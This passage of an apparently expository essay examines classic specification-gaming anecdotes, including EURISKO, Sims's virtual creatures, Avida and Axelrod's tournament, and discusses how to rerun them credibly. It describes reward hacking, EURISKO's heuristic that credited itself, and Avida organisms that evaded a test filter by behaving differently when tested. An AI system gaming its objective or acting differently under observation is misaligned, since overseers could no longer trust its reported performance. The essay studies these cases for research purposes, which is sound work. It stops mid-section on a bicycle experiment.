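# Rerunning Classic Evolutionary and Reinforcement-Learning Anecdotes: What Blocks It and How to Do It Credibly

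## What the anecdotes claim and what rerunning them means

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective while defeating the purpose behind it. Programs that improve by trial and error have produced cases of it since about 1980. Most people know these cases as short anecdotes, such as the virtual creatures that were supposed to evolve to walk but grew tall and fell over, or the racing boat that circled for points and never finished. Writers on AI safety often cite these anecdotes. In July 2026, forum posts were still linking to *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the best-known list of them.

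Attempts to produce the behaviour again are much rarer. A rerun is any such attempt, from restarting the original program to writing a new one based on a published description. What a rerun can show depends on how the behaviour arose and what the anecdote claims.

### How a program comes to game its objective

Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, reduce an evolutionary algorithm to replication, variation and selection. The program holds a population of candidate solutions, each with a data structure that serves as its genome. It copies genomes, changes the copies at random, and scores every candidate with a fitness function, a formula in which the researcher tries to express what the candidates should achieve. It then makes more copies of the high scorers, drops the low scorers, and repeats the cycle. For a legged robot, the fitness function might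 be the distance the robot covers before it falls, which rewards any way of covering distance, not only walking.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment (such as the picture on a game screen), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. It learns from this experience by adjusting its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its total reward. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight and maximise a sum of the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a little below 1. A small reward that the agent can collect for ever may outweigh a large one that ends the game. In an invented example with γ = 0.99, one point every ten steps gives a discounted total of about 10.5, which beats a finishing bonus of 10. Designers often add small intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn, which is called reward shaping. Krakovna,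 Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping can change which policy is optimal, and they explain the circling boat this way.

Their leading example is a Lego task. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up a block and placing it is hard, and the agent instead collected the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face was raised off the table. When the objective is a reward signal, as it was here, researchers also call this behaviour reward hacking.

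Whether such an outcome counts as a failure depends on the researcher's goal. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flipped block is a good sign for someone who develops learning algorithms, since the agent found a new way to maximise what it was told to maximise. Someone who wants stacked blocks will find it a nuisance, and will usually repair the objective and carry on. Lehman and colleagues describe how researchers fix the bug, redirect the experiment and tell the story at conferences. Researchers then have less reason to keep the flawed code than the corrected version, although a later rerun would need the flawed code.

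### Two collections and the evidence inside them

Lehman and colleagues wanted to record the stories before they were lost. They sent a call to the digital-evolution field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. It went online in 2018 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so every story has a named, first-hand witness, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked. This makes it good testimony, but it is still testimony, sometimes about experiments that were two decades old. Not all 32 anecdotes are cases of specification gaming. The paper's four categories are misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology, and the last two consist largely of welcome surprises.

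Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, assembled the other collection in April 2018. She merged several existing lists, including those by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and opened a form where anyone could submit a case. To be included, a behaviour had to be clearly a hack and not just a poor solution. The list began with 30 entries and grew to around 60 in two years. A copy stored in April 2024, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62.

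That spreadsheet has columns for the title, a description, a link to a video or image, the authors, the original source and the person who passed the case on. It has no column for the number of runs, the algorithm's settings or whether code is available. Many of the original sources are research papers, some with video, but others are online posts. The source for the Roomba that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the rear, is a tweet. The source for an image classifier that inferred labels from where files sat on a hard drive is a comment on the discussion site Hacker News. The source for a robot arm that moved the table instead of the block is an issue that a user filed on GitHub, the code-hosting site.

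The two collections also overlap. Of the 62 entries, 12 list Lehman and colleagues' collection as where the compiler found the case, and another two (a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents and a search for carbon structures that put every atom at one point) list it as the original source. Citing both collections for any of these 14 cases therefore does not provide independent support.

### Existence claims and frequency claims

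An anecdote can support an existence claim, which is that the behaviour happened at least once or is possible in the environment. It can also support a frequency claim, which is that a given training method produces the behaviour in some share of runs. The tic-tac-toe case shows how much the two can differ.

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen taught a graduate class in artificial intelligence at the University of Texas at Austin, whose final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board. Most students submitted conventional search programs. One entry was an evolved neural network that encoded its moves through units with an exponential activation function, which let it choose squares extremely far away. Opponents stored the board in memory and enlarged it to include each new move. When the network opened with a very distant move, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the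 match. Lehman and colleagues report that this led to "a lot of wins".

The mechanism is specific and plausible, and a participant vouches for it, so the account is quite strong evidence that evolution can find a winning move unrelated to playing well. But the only quantity in it is "a lot". The account omits the number of matches, the number of crashed opponents, and how many times the student evolved the network, so nobody could use it to estimate how likely a second attempt would be to produce the same result.

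Some accounts suggest how often the behaviour appeared. Peter Krcah, who bred virtual creatures to jump, "occasionally" got tall static towers that scored well without moving. In the spreadsheet's entry on a hide-and-seek game, the hiding agents learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run off with it endlessly. Readers can infer that the behaviour won't appear every time, but neither account gives a rate that a rerun could confirm or contradict.

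A single run reveals little about how often a result occurs. *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (Benureau and Rougier, 2017) illustrates this with a few lines of Python that take ten random steps, each up or down. The seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the whole walk. With seed 439, all ten steps go up. Anyone can reproduce this valid output, but the chance of such a walk is 1 in 1,024, and a reader who saw only this one would badly misjudge the program. Anecdotes are published because somebody found the run surprising. A collection of them leaves out the runs in which nothing odd happened, so it can't be used to calculate how often the surprising behavior occurs.

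How much this matters depends on what the anecdote is used to argue. People who use the list to explain safety problems tend to want a proof of concept, and one authentic case is enough for that. Krakovna and colleagues go further, writing that such behaviours "are common". The list supports this if it means that many cases are known, but not if it means that a large share of training runs produce them. They also suggest that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Sixty anecdotes from sixty different set-ups cannot test this, because it is a comparison of rates between algorithms. Testing it requires a re-measurement, which is a rerun that reports how often a behaviour, defined in advance, occurs over a stated number of runs.

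### Grades of rerun

Reruns differ in how much of the original they keep. Benureau and Rougier name five properties that scientific code should have, and four of them help to sort reruns: the code should be re-runnable, repeatable, reproducible and replicable. (The remaining one, reusable, concerns how easily other people can understand and modify it.)

A same-code, same-platform rerun uses the original program on the original kind of machine, or in a faithful recreation of its software environment. Code that still executes is re-runnable, and code that gives the same output on every run is repeatable. For an ordinary sequential program, repeatability mostly requires recording the random seed. If everything needed has survived, the rerun should match the original digit for digit, and it can then establish whether the reported episode happened as described.

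A rerun can use the original code on a new platform, where the language version, the libraries or the hardware have changed. Even a small change can alter the result. Benureau and Rougier's random walk, with seed 1, ends at −2 under Python 3.2 and at 0 under Python 3.3, because the language's developers changed the random-number module between the two versions. The program runs without errors in both. Benureau and Rougier call a result reproducible if another researcher can obtain it again from the original code and data, and they insist that this requires a record of the exact environment. In an evolutionary run, a different stream of random numbers can lead to a different creature, so a failed rerun of this kind may be due to the platform alone.

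**Writing new code from the description** is a reimplementation, and a result that survives it is replicable in Benureau and Rougier's sense. When the source code is gone, this is the only way to repeat the experiment itself. Published descriptions leave out details, usually to keep the explanation uncluttered. Even a two-sentence account of the random walk omits the starting position and leaves unclear whether a draw of exactly zero is a step up or down. Benureau and Rougier add that a researcher who has only the article often cannot tell why a replication failed, and will be inclined to report only the successes.

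They value new code because it is unlikely to repeat an error in the old code. That can be a drawback when rerunning specification-gaming anecdotes, because many of them are about a system exploiting such an error. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft on a carrier deck, and they earned perfect scores by pushing a force calculation past the largest number the program could store, which made it roll over to zero. A careful reimplementation with a sounder force calculation would not have this loophole, so its failure to produce the trick would give no evidence about whether Feldt's controllers had used it.

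In **a new experiment on the same idea**, the experimenter drops the original design and tests whether the same kind of objective leads to the same kind of gaming elsewhere. In *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, Plesser (2018) notes that scientists expect independent confirmation of basic findings by "different experimental means". He recommends a vocabulary from Goodman and colleagues in which "inferential reproducibility" means reaching the same conclusion from a separate study or a reanalysis. Krcah's jumping creatures come close to this, although he did not set out to test an anecdote. He built on Karl Sims's falling creatures of 1994 with a different simulator and a different goal, and again used body height as a proxy for movement. His result strengthens the general claim that such fitness functions can be gamed, but it doesn't establish what happened on Sims's computer.

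Different organizations have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Until 2020 it said "replicated" when the second team used the original authors' code and "reproduced" when that team built everything from scratch. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match usage in other sciences. The old policy is still online as ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, but it now contradicts itself, because its revised glossary ties "reproducibility" to the original authors' artifacts while its "Results Reproduced" badge requires the second team to work without them. Economists generally make no distinction and use "replicate" for both, according to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018). A report that someone has "replicated" an anecdote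 therefore means little unless it says which code they ran, and on what.

| Grade of rerun | Benureau and Rougier | ACM badge since 2020, for a different team |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same platform | re-runnable, repeatable | Results Reproduced |
| Same code, new platform | reproducible | Results Reproduced |
| New code from the description | replicable | Results Replicated |
| New experiment on the same idea | no term | no badge |

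### Age and difficulty

The classic cases run from about 1980 to 2018. Around 1980, Douglas Lenat was developing Eurisko, a program that later won a fleet-design competition two years in a row by using loopholes in the rules. In 2018, an agent playing the Atari game Q*bert hit an unexplained bug and collected nearly a million points. Older cases might be expected to be harder to rerun because code decays with age, as Benureau and Rougier stress. Updating a neglected ten-year-old program is slow and risky, since each change may alter what the program does.

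A case's age is a poor guide to how hard it is to rerun. Sims described his creatures in a 1994 conference paper, and anyone can try to reimplement them from it. The boat race dates from 2016 and depended on a commercial browser game and on software that its makers no longer support. The Roomba's owner posted a few sentences on social media that outline the reward scheme but don't describe the network, the training time or the room.

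## Recovering lost source code

Rerunning an experiment with its original code requires finding that code, and usually no one looks after research code. A student graduates and leaves a thesis program in an account that the university later closes. A laboratory scraps an old computer along with the only drive that could read its tapes. Karl Sims's program for the falling creatures is among the programs now missing.

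Some programs never existed as ordinary text files. This could happen in Interlisp, for example, a version of the programming language Lisp that Xerox researchers developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, explains that Interlisp's operating system, editor and debugger used the same language as the user's own program, and that the user could change any of them without leaving the system. A programmer could save the whole contents of memory as an image and resume from it later. The image contained the program, but only a matching version of Interlisp could open it. If nobody exported the functions as text before the hardware disappeared, a tape could hold a complete copy of the program that no available machine could run.

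ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* tested how well old code survives. The journal, which publishes reruns of computational research, invited scientists who had published a paper with computed results before 2010 to run their own code again on modern hardware and software. They had to change as little as possible and try to get exactly the published results, and they could not rewrite the program. The organisers asked for failures as well as successes and expected most entries to be failures. They warned that the first problem might be finding the source code. Other likely problems included a library that no longer exists anywhere, a program that crashes before it gives a result, and an author who no longer remembers how to start it.

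By August 2020, a few months after the deadline, entrants had proposed 43 articles and written 28 reports. The journal had accepted 13 reports, and 11 reruns had succeeded. On these interim counts, the successes were about two-fifths of the reports written and about a quarter of the articles proposed. The sample probably overstates how often old code can be rerun. People volunteered, and ReScience told anyone who had lost their code that they would mostly need a good story about the loss. Every entrant was also the original author and could draw on memories of the program, unlike someone rerunning another person's anecdote.

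### EURISKO and the rule that credited itself

One of the oldest specification-gaming anecdotes comes from EURISKO, a program that seemed lost for about forty years. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, his program for proposing mathematical concepts. EURISKO was meant to find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, as well as new concepts. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program stored both as "units", which are records with named slots. One slot held the unit's worth, a number between 0 and 1,000 that rose or fell with the unit's usefulness. Another, MyCreator, held the name of the person or heuristic that had made the unit. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every unit's MyCreator slot contained Lenat's name at the start, and more and more of these slots held the names of heuristics as the program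 ran.

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see why it was so good. Watching it run, they found that whenever EURISKO produced a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent because heuristics had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually protected a small layer of code from them.

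This is a first-hand account in a scientific journal, with a clear mechanism and an unusually specific detail, the number 999, so it supports the existence claim quite well. It doesn't include the date of the episode, a listing of H59 or the number of runs. Lenat refers to a "generic type" of trick, which suggests that he saw it more than once, but he doesn't say how often.

The other EURISKO anecdote has more witnesses. In one version of the science-fiction game Traveller, players design a war fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered EURISKO's designs in the American national tournaments of 1981 and 1982 and won both. Most of his opponents in 1981 had about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small missile weapons.

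Lenat says that the program found loopholes in the rules, not insights into naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. EURISKO also designed a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If a battle went badly, this ship could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would effectively start again. The organisers banned such repairs for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of mostly very fast, unarmoured ships. The designs did what Lenat wanted, which was to win, but not what the rule writers intended.

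Lenat published little about how the program worked internally, and in later decades he said that he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. Both have since been found, as the pseudonymous programmer White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. On 24 November 2023, while discussing AM in an online chat, White_Flame went back to Lenat's doctoral thesis, which names the four files that made up the program. The name "AM" is useless as a search term, but searching for the file names led straight to SAILDART, an online archive run by Bruce Baumgart. It holds the backup tapes that the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory recorded between 1972 and 1990 (Baumgart, 2018, *SAILDART Prolegomenon 2018*).

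Earlier searches missed Lenat's directories on SAILDART because they were password-protected until his death in 2023. The directories contained AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. White_Flame copied the two programs to GitHub. The AM repository, *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, includes a quotation from the thesis describing the program's original environment, a PDP-10 computer with the January 1975 release of Interlisp.

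The files would have been of little use without a working Interlisp. Some of Interlisp's original developers had started to revive Medley, its final version, in 2020. Young and colleagues report that the volunteers began with large fragments from at least three sources, each a slightly different version, and needed a year to assemble a working build. Xerox's workstations had run Interlisp through microcode, the lowest level of a processor's instructions, which modern machines do not provide. An earlier team had replaced the microcode with a C program, which the volunteers updated for current operating systems. They also fixed bugs in how the system handled dates after 1999.

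A programmer called seveno4 then got EURISKO to run on Medley, "with almost no changes" according to White_Flame. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives the commands for compiling, loading and starting the program, but no output from it. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 thread on a Traveller forum, relays a promise that the Traveller material will follow but reports no battles. Getting EURISKO running again is a considerable achievement, but no report has come to light of the self-crediting heuristic or the winning fleets appearing in the revived program.

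The recovered code may be the wrong version. Lenat ran the Traveller experiments on Xerox 1100 workstations, but the tapes came from the Stanford laboratory. Any later version that stayed on the workstations is presumably lost, since Lenat kept no copy. The version's date matters for H59, because a version saved after Lenat added the protected layer should block the trick. The units may help date the files because they include their creation dates. For example, the energy gun in Lenat's paper is stamped 4 June 1981. The three heuristics he added by hand for simulating battles are H61, H62 and H63, so if he numbered heuristics in order, H59 is older than the Traveller work.

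Even a small fix to Interlisp can remove an improvement that EURISKO found. Lisp has a quick test, EQ, for whether two items are the same object, and a more thorough one, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO tried putting the quick test before the thorough one, and to Lenat's surprise this made the program faster. The gain came from a bug in the Xerox version of Interlisp, which the developers fixed immediately. A rerun on the fixed version should not show the gain, even if the EURISKO code is faithful to the original. Medley's developers acknowledge on their website, *The Medley Interlisp Project*, that bug fixes can conflict with backward compatibility. They also offer an emulator, a program that imitates an old machine, for the Xerox 1108. It is slow, but it runs old software unchanged and would allow a closer rerun than Medley.

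The hardest thing to recover is Lenat's own part in the results. EURISKO used about 1,300 hours of computing time on the fleets. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed its work, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he understood and liked. He credited himself with 60% of the first win and the program with 40%. Without a record of his decisions, nobody can repeat the experiment, even with the right code. A new experiment would need to either exclude human intervention or follow a written rule for what a person may delete or reward.

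Researchers can check the fleets without EURISKO. Lenat states that a complete listing of the 1981 design appeared in print, and the game's publisher sold the rules. Anyone with both could simulate the battles and compare them with the typical battle he describes, in which 81 of his ships faced 15 after the first exchange of fire and 70 faced 11 after the second. A match would confirm that the loopholes were real and that the fleet exploited them. It would not show how often EURISKO finds such a fleet or how much Lenat contributed to finding it.

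### Axelrod's second tournament

The best precedent for recovering an old experiment comes from game theory, though it is not an example of specification gaming. It went beyond recovering code to measuring results. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, won both tournaments.

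The source code of Axelrod's first prisoner's dilemma tournament, which had 14 entries, is lost. Only the published report remains, so the tournament can't be rerun with the original code. The 63 strategies submitted to the second tournament survived in a single Fortran file on a University of Michigan web page, last updated in 1996, but the program that ran the final tournament is lost.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, stripped the web formatting from the Fortran code and made only the changes a modern compiler needed. Each strategy is a function that takes six numbers: the opponent's last move, the player's own last move, the turn, the two scores and a random number. It returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. They also wrote an adapter to run these functions in Axelrod-Python, a modern open-source library for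 such tournaments. At every turn, the adapter converts the match history into the six numbers, calls the Fortran function and passes its move back. They therefore didn't have to rewrite any strategy from a verbal description, and for several strategies the Fortran code is the only description left.

Knight and colleagues still had to fill gaps in the settings. Axelrod wrote that each pair of players met five times, but he printed only four match lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. He gave the average as 151, which makes the missing length 156. They could not recover his random seed, and some strategies make random choices, so they could not reproduce his tournament exactly. Instead, they ran it 25,000 times.

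Tit for Tat again had the best overall result, and the strategy that finished last in Axelrod's tournament finished last again. Of the 63 strategies, 40 changed rank. Most of those moved one to three places, but two moved ten. One rose from 46th to 36th, and the other, called Champion after its author, fell from 2nd to 12th.

Knight and colleagues found a bug in Champion, which counts how often the opponent has cooperated but never resets the count to zero. The count can carry over from one match to the next, making the opponent look more cooperative than it is, and Champion then retaliates less. Knight and colleagues added a line to reset it. It is unclear whether the bug affected Axelrod's results, because the count would have started at zero each time if he ran the matches separately. A new version of Champion, written from Axelrod's description, also fell in the ranking, which suggests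 that the repair alone does not explain the repaired version's drop. Repairing the bug was reasonable here because the aim was to rank the strategies as their authors intended. Where a program exploited a bug, as in Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment, the experimenter should also keep an unrepaired version.

The surviving Fortran also isn't quite the 1979 code. A comment in the Tit for Tat function, signed "Ax", records a replacement in July 1993, and another in Champion marks a line added that month. Knight and colleagues list an unknown change to Champion among the possible reasons for its fall, along with chance and differences between old and new compilers.

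In the repeated runs, Tit for Tat won about 63% of the tournaments, and a strategy by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won about 31%. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's single tournament, but with a different random seed he would have announced another winner more than a third of the time. The result also depends on which strategies compete. When Knight and colleagues combined the old strategies with more than 200 from the modern library, Borufsen's ranked highest among the originals, in 16th place overall.

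### Avida: code that was never lost

By contrast, Avida's developers still maintain it as open-source software, so anyone can run it. This system for experiments on evolution contains a population of short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional mutations, and compete for space. A program that performs certain calculations on its input numbers earns extra processor time, which lets it copy itself faster.

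In Lehman and colleagues' collection, Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, describes trying to study how its digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. To do this, he needed to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He set Avida to pause at each mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and remove the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to climb anyway.

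The test environment had always supplied the same inputs. Mutants that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs looked harmless in the test, then replicated quickly in the main population. Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main population. Replication rates still rose, because organisms now randomly performed or skipped the calculations that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

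Avida's current code is a good start for a rerun, but it may lack the filter Ofria used. He wrote the filter for one study, and the anecdote depends on a flaw in it that he later fixed. If he never added the flawed version to the public code, no release will contain it. Even with the exact release, a rerun would need his configuration, including the mutation rate, the rewards for each calculation, the length of the run and the test inputs, none of which appear in the published story. Axelrod's case has the opposite problem, because the code for the players survived but the code for the tournament did not.

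A researcher could rebuild the filter in today's Avida, deliberately fix the test inputs, and count the runs in which replication rates start to climb again. If the story is right, organisms that shut down completely in the test should do well when its inputs are fixed and lose that advantage when they vary, and Ofria's final method should stop both tricks. If the behaviour returned, the result would strongly support the mechanism and show how often the behaviour occurs under the settings used. Repeated failures would be much harder to interpret, because Ofria's organisms may have had a higher mutation rate or more time.

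## Rebuilding an experiment from its published description

When the original program is unavailable, a rerun has to start from what its author published. Karl Sims described his virtual creatures, a large system, in eight pages, and at least four teams have built something like it. A simulated bicycle from 1998 is much simpler. It consists of equations of motion and a reward, and anyone can work out much of its best-known failure by hand.

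### What Sims built

Sims's creatures are rigid blocks connected by joints. The genome is a directed graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. Each node describes one block, including its dimensions and the joint that attaches it to its parent. Each arrow gives the position of a child block on its parent. The program builds the body by following the arrows from a root node. If an arrow leads from a node back to itself, the block repeats up to a set limit, so a short genome can produce a long chain of blocks.

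Each node also contains a smaller graph, the control network for that block. Unlike ordinary artificial neurons, some of its units multiply or compare signals, and others produce waves without any input, which makes rhythmic movement easy to evolve. Sensors supply joint angles, contacts and the direction of a light, and the network's outputs become forces at the joints.

On land, a creature's score was its horizontal speed over about ten simulated seconds. Sims typically used a population of 300, kept the best fifth in each generation, and stopped after 50 to 100 generations. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on 32 processors of a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel supercomputer.

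According to Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sims, Sims's first attempts to evolve walking produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Falling can earn a score even in a simulator with no faults. When a uniform rigid pole of height h tips over about its foot, its centre of mass moves h/2 sideways. Over a ten-second test, its average speed is h/20 per second, so the score is proportional to the pole's height. A four-metre pole scores 0.2 metres per second, which is more than any creature that lies still.

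Other creatures exploited errors in the physics. Sims's simulator at first used the Euler method, which calculates motion in small time steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each step. The errors are small for slow movement but can build up for fast movement. Some swimmers twitched small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Some jumpers triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking two of their own corners together, and the fault threw them into the air.

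Gaming caused by the objective should carry over to a new simulator if the objective stays the same and the genome can still describe the necessary bodies, but gaming caused by a simulator bug may vanish with the bug, as in Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment. Retellings sometimes confuse the two causes. *The creative evolution of digital organisms* (2019), a short retelling of the anecdotes, attributes the somersaults to a bug in the physics engine. A reader who believed this would expect better physics to stop the falling, and would misread a rerun in which the falling came back.

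### What is left of the original

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), the web page for the project's video, credits Sims with the software and lists papers and videos, but offers no source code. It links to a reel of "bloopers" showing unexpected methods of cheating. This film is better evidence that the behaviour occurred than most anecdotes have, but neither it nor Sims's technical account shows how often it occurred. Sims ran many separate evolutions and inspected the most successful creatures from each.

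Even with Sims's original code, the same seed, and a working CM-5, a rerun might produce different creatures. To keep the processors busy, his program started a new generation before it had finished testing the previous one, and skipped the creatures whose simulations were slow. Which creatures got to breed therefore depended partly on the timing of the machine.

A larger difficulty is that Sims described his system only after repairing it. He had replaced the Euler method with a more accurate one that adjusts its step size. To prevent creatures from scoring well by falling, he had also made each one collapse without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass stopped sinking, before scoring began. Anyone who follows his description faithfully will therefore include the fixes for at least two of the anecdotes.

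Only one of the fixes is easy to undo. A reimplementer can look for falling creatures by leaving out the settling period. Looking for twitching swimmers requires restoring the Euler method and guessing the step size, which determines how large the errors are. The self-striking jumpers are the hardest to reproduce, because the accounts describe what the collision fault did but not the code that caused it.

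### Four reimplementations

Simulating the physics was the main obstacle to repeating Sims's work. Ray (2000) reports in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets* that Sims said it was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95% of the computing time. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary PCs were fast enough for this, and several companies sold ready-made physics engines.

Taylor and Massey's *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001) describes a reimplementation they wrote while working at one such company, MathEngine. They kept Sims's genome and control network almost unchanged, along with his population size and number of generations. They replaced his blocks with round-ended cylinders, which are quicker to check for collisions. Their muscles turned a joint towards a requested angle instead of applying a force as Sims's did, and this made useful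 movements evolve much faster. A run took four to eight hours on a single PC. Many of the swimmers were snake-like, and others rowed or moved like a corkscrew. Some crawlers also evolved.

Taylor and Massey also got specification gaming, though of a different kind from Sims's. When they scored creatures by how far their centre of mass moved, some swimmers gave one push, coasted and stopped. These swimmers beat most random creatures, so they took over early, and the population often had no easy route to anything better. Sims had guarded against single pushes by giving more weight to speed late in the test. Taylor and Massey tried the same kind of scoring, and it helped, but their populations still got stuck fairly often.

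In other runs, the creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted the centre of mass without any sustained swimming. This resembles falling over, since in both cases the creature gains distance once from its starting posture. Taylor and Massey came to think that almost any simple score would allow some exploit of this kind.

How often this happened is unknown, because the experimenters mention "many cases" and "some runs" but give no total. They also looked at runs after a few generations and continued only those that seemed interesting, so even a full count of their finished runs would give a biased estimate of the rate.

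In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution* (2005), Miconi and Channon were unimpressed by Taylor and Massey's creatures and complained that missing details about Sims's system had hindered replication. They published a complete description and the source code of their own version. It used ordinary artificial neurons instead of Sims's special units, so any rhythm had to come from several neurons acting together. Their version also dropped the self-repeating genome and allowed only hinge joints.

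Miconi and Channon reported 15 runs. One produced nothing of interest, and another improved late but was still doing poorly at the end. The rest evolved crawlers, snakes and "bouncers" that propelled themselves by quick oscillations. They defined efficient locomotion as repeated, oscillating propulsion. This makes their paper the closest thing to a re-measurement of Sims's walkers.

It doesn't measure the falling. Each test lasted 100 simulated seconds, and they ignored the first eighth expressly to penalise creatures that score just by being long and falling over. They don't say whether they had seen this happen or only expected it. Either way, finding no fallers in their 15 runs isn't evidence against the anecdote.

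Their program could supply the missing number with few changes. An experimenter would score creatures from the first moment, shorten the test to Sims's ten seconds, and count the runs in which the best creature gets most of its distance from one fall. The shorter test matters because a creature gains distance from a fall only once, while a crawler keeps adding to its distance. In a 100-second test, falling might dominate the early generations and then disappear.

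Chaumont, Egli and Adami, in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* (2006), kept Sims's blocks and graph genome but used the Open Dynamics Engine, a free physics engine. They repeated his walking experiment to check their design and report many of his gaits and a few new ones. They don't say how many runs this took, and they mention no creatures that scored by falling. The engine didn't simulate fluids, so they couldn't reproduce Sims's swimmers.

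They then rewarded creatures for throwing a block as far as possible, and plotted the results of 17 runs. One creature, the "acrobat", starts by standing on the block, then somersaults and lets go of it at the top. The acrobat looks a lot like Sims's tumblers, but it isn't an example of specification gaming, because the task was to throw the block far and it did.

Krcah's jumping creatures are the best evidence that such tricks can recur in a different simulator. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Apart from the occasional static tower, this produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. He then scored each creature by how high above the ground its initially lowest block rose. Some creatures improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. Lehman and colleagues explain that a large head on a long thin pole kicked its foot off the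 ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Sims scored jumping by the maximum height of the creature's lowest part. His wording could mean either the part that is lowest at each moment or the part that was lowest at the start. On the first reading, a pole that lands on its head scores almost nothing, because the head is now the lowest part. On the second, it scores roughly its own height. Two careful programmers could therefore implement his description differently, and only one version would contain the loophole.

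### Testing the two predictions

The record supports the first prediction in a general form. Krcah's towers and pole-vaulters and Taylor and Massey's unfolding swimmers arose in simulators that Sims had no part in, and all of them scored through body shape or starting posture. But none of the four reimplementations reports the case Sims described, in which tall bodies fell over to gain speed. The evidence that he saw it is his testimony and the video. Given the mechanics, the same score would very likely reward falling in other simulators, but these papers don't report how often evolution finds it.

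None of the four mentions twitching swimmers or jumpers that strike themselves. The second prediction implies this absence, but the support is weak because Taylor and Massey stopped the test of any creature that set off too many warnings from the physics engine or whose parts reached impossible speeds. They meant this filter to catch creatures that "exploded" when numerical errors built up, but it would probably have caught some creatures that exploited such errors as well. Ray used the same engine but chose the parents by eye, and deliberately bred creatures whose parts flew apart and came back together.

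A hobby project provides a clearer test. *Genetic Robots* is a programmer's account of evolving simple simulated robots to travel as far as possible in a fixed time. The program kept producing a pogo stick, even when he varied gravity from one generation to the next. He then found a bug that made the heavy top end fall too slowly. After he fixed it, the program produced a leaning triangle, and nothing he tried brought the simple pogo stick back. This is one person's informal report with no count of runs, but he fixed the bug while keeping the same program and goal, which allows a before-and-after comparison that none of the published reimplementations can provide.

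A new simulator can also bring new bugs. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that ran faster by using longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures of only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground during the long steps before the program detected the contact. The force that pushed them back out made the creatures vibrate across the floor. Sims's jumpers had also gained energy from a faulty response to contact. A rerun in different software may therefore produce a similar trick instead of the reported one, and the experimenter should report it as a new case, not as a confirmation of the old one.

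### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean. The paper gives the equations of motion, the masses and lengths, a speed of 10 km/h and a time step of 0.01 seconds, so a reader can rebuild the simulator with much less guesswork than Sims's requires.

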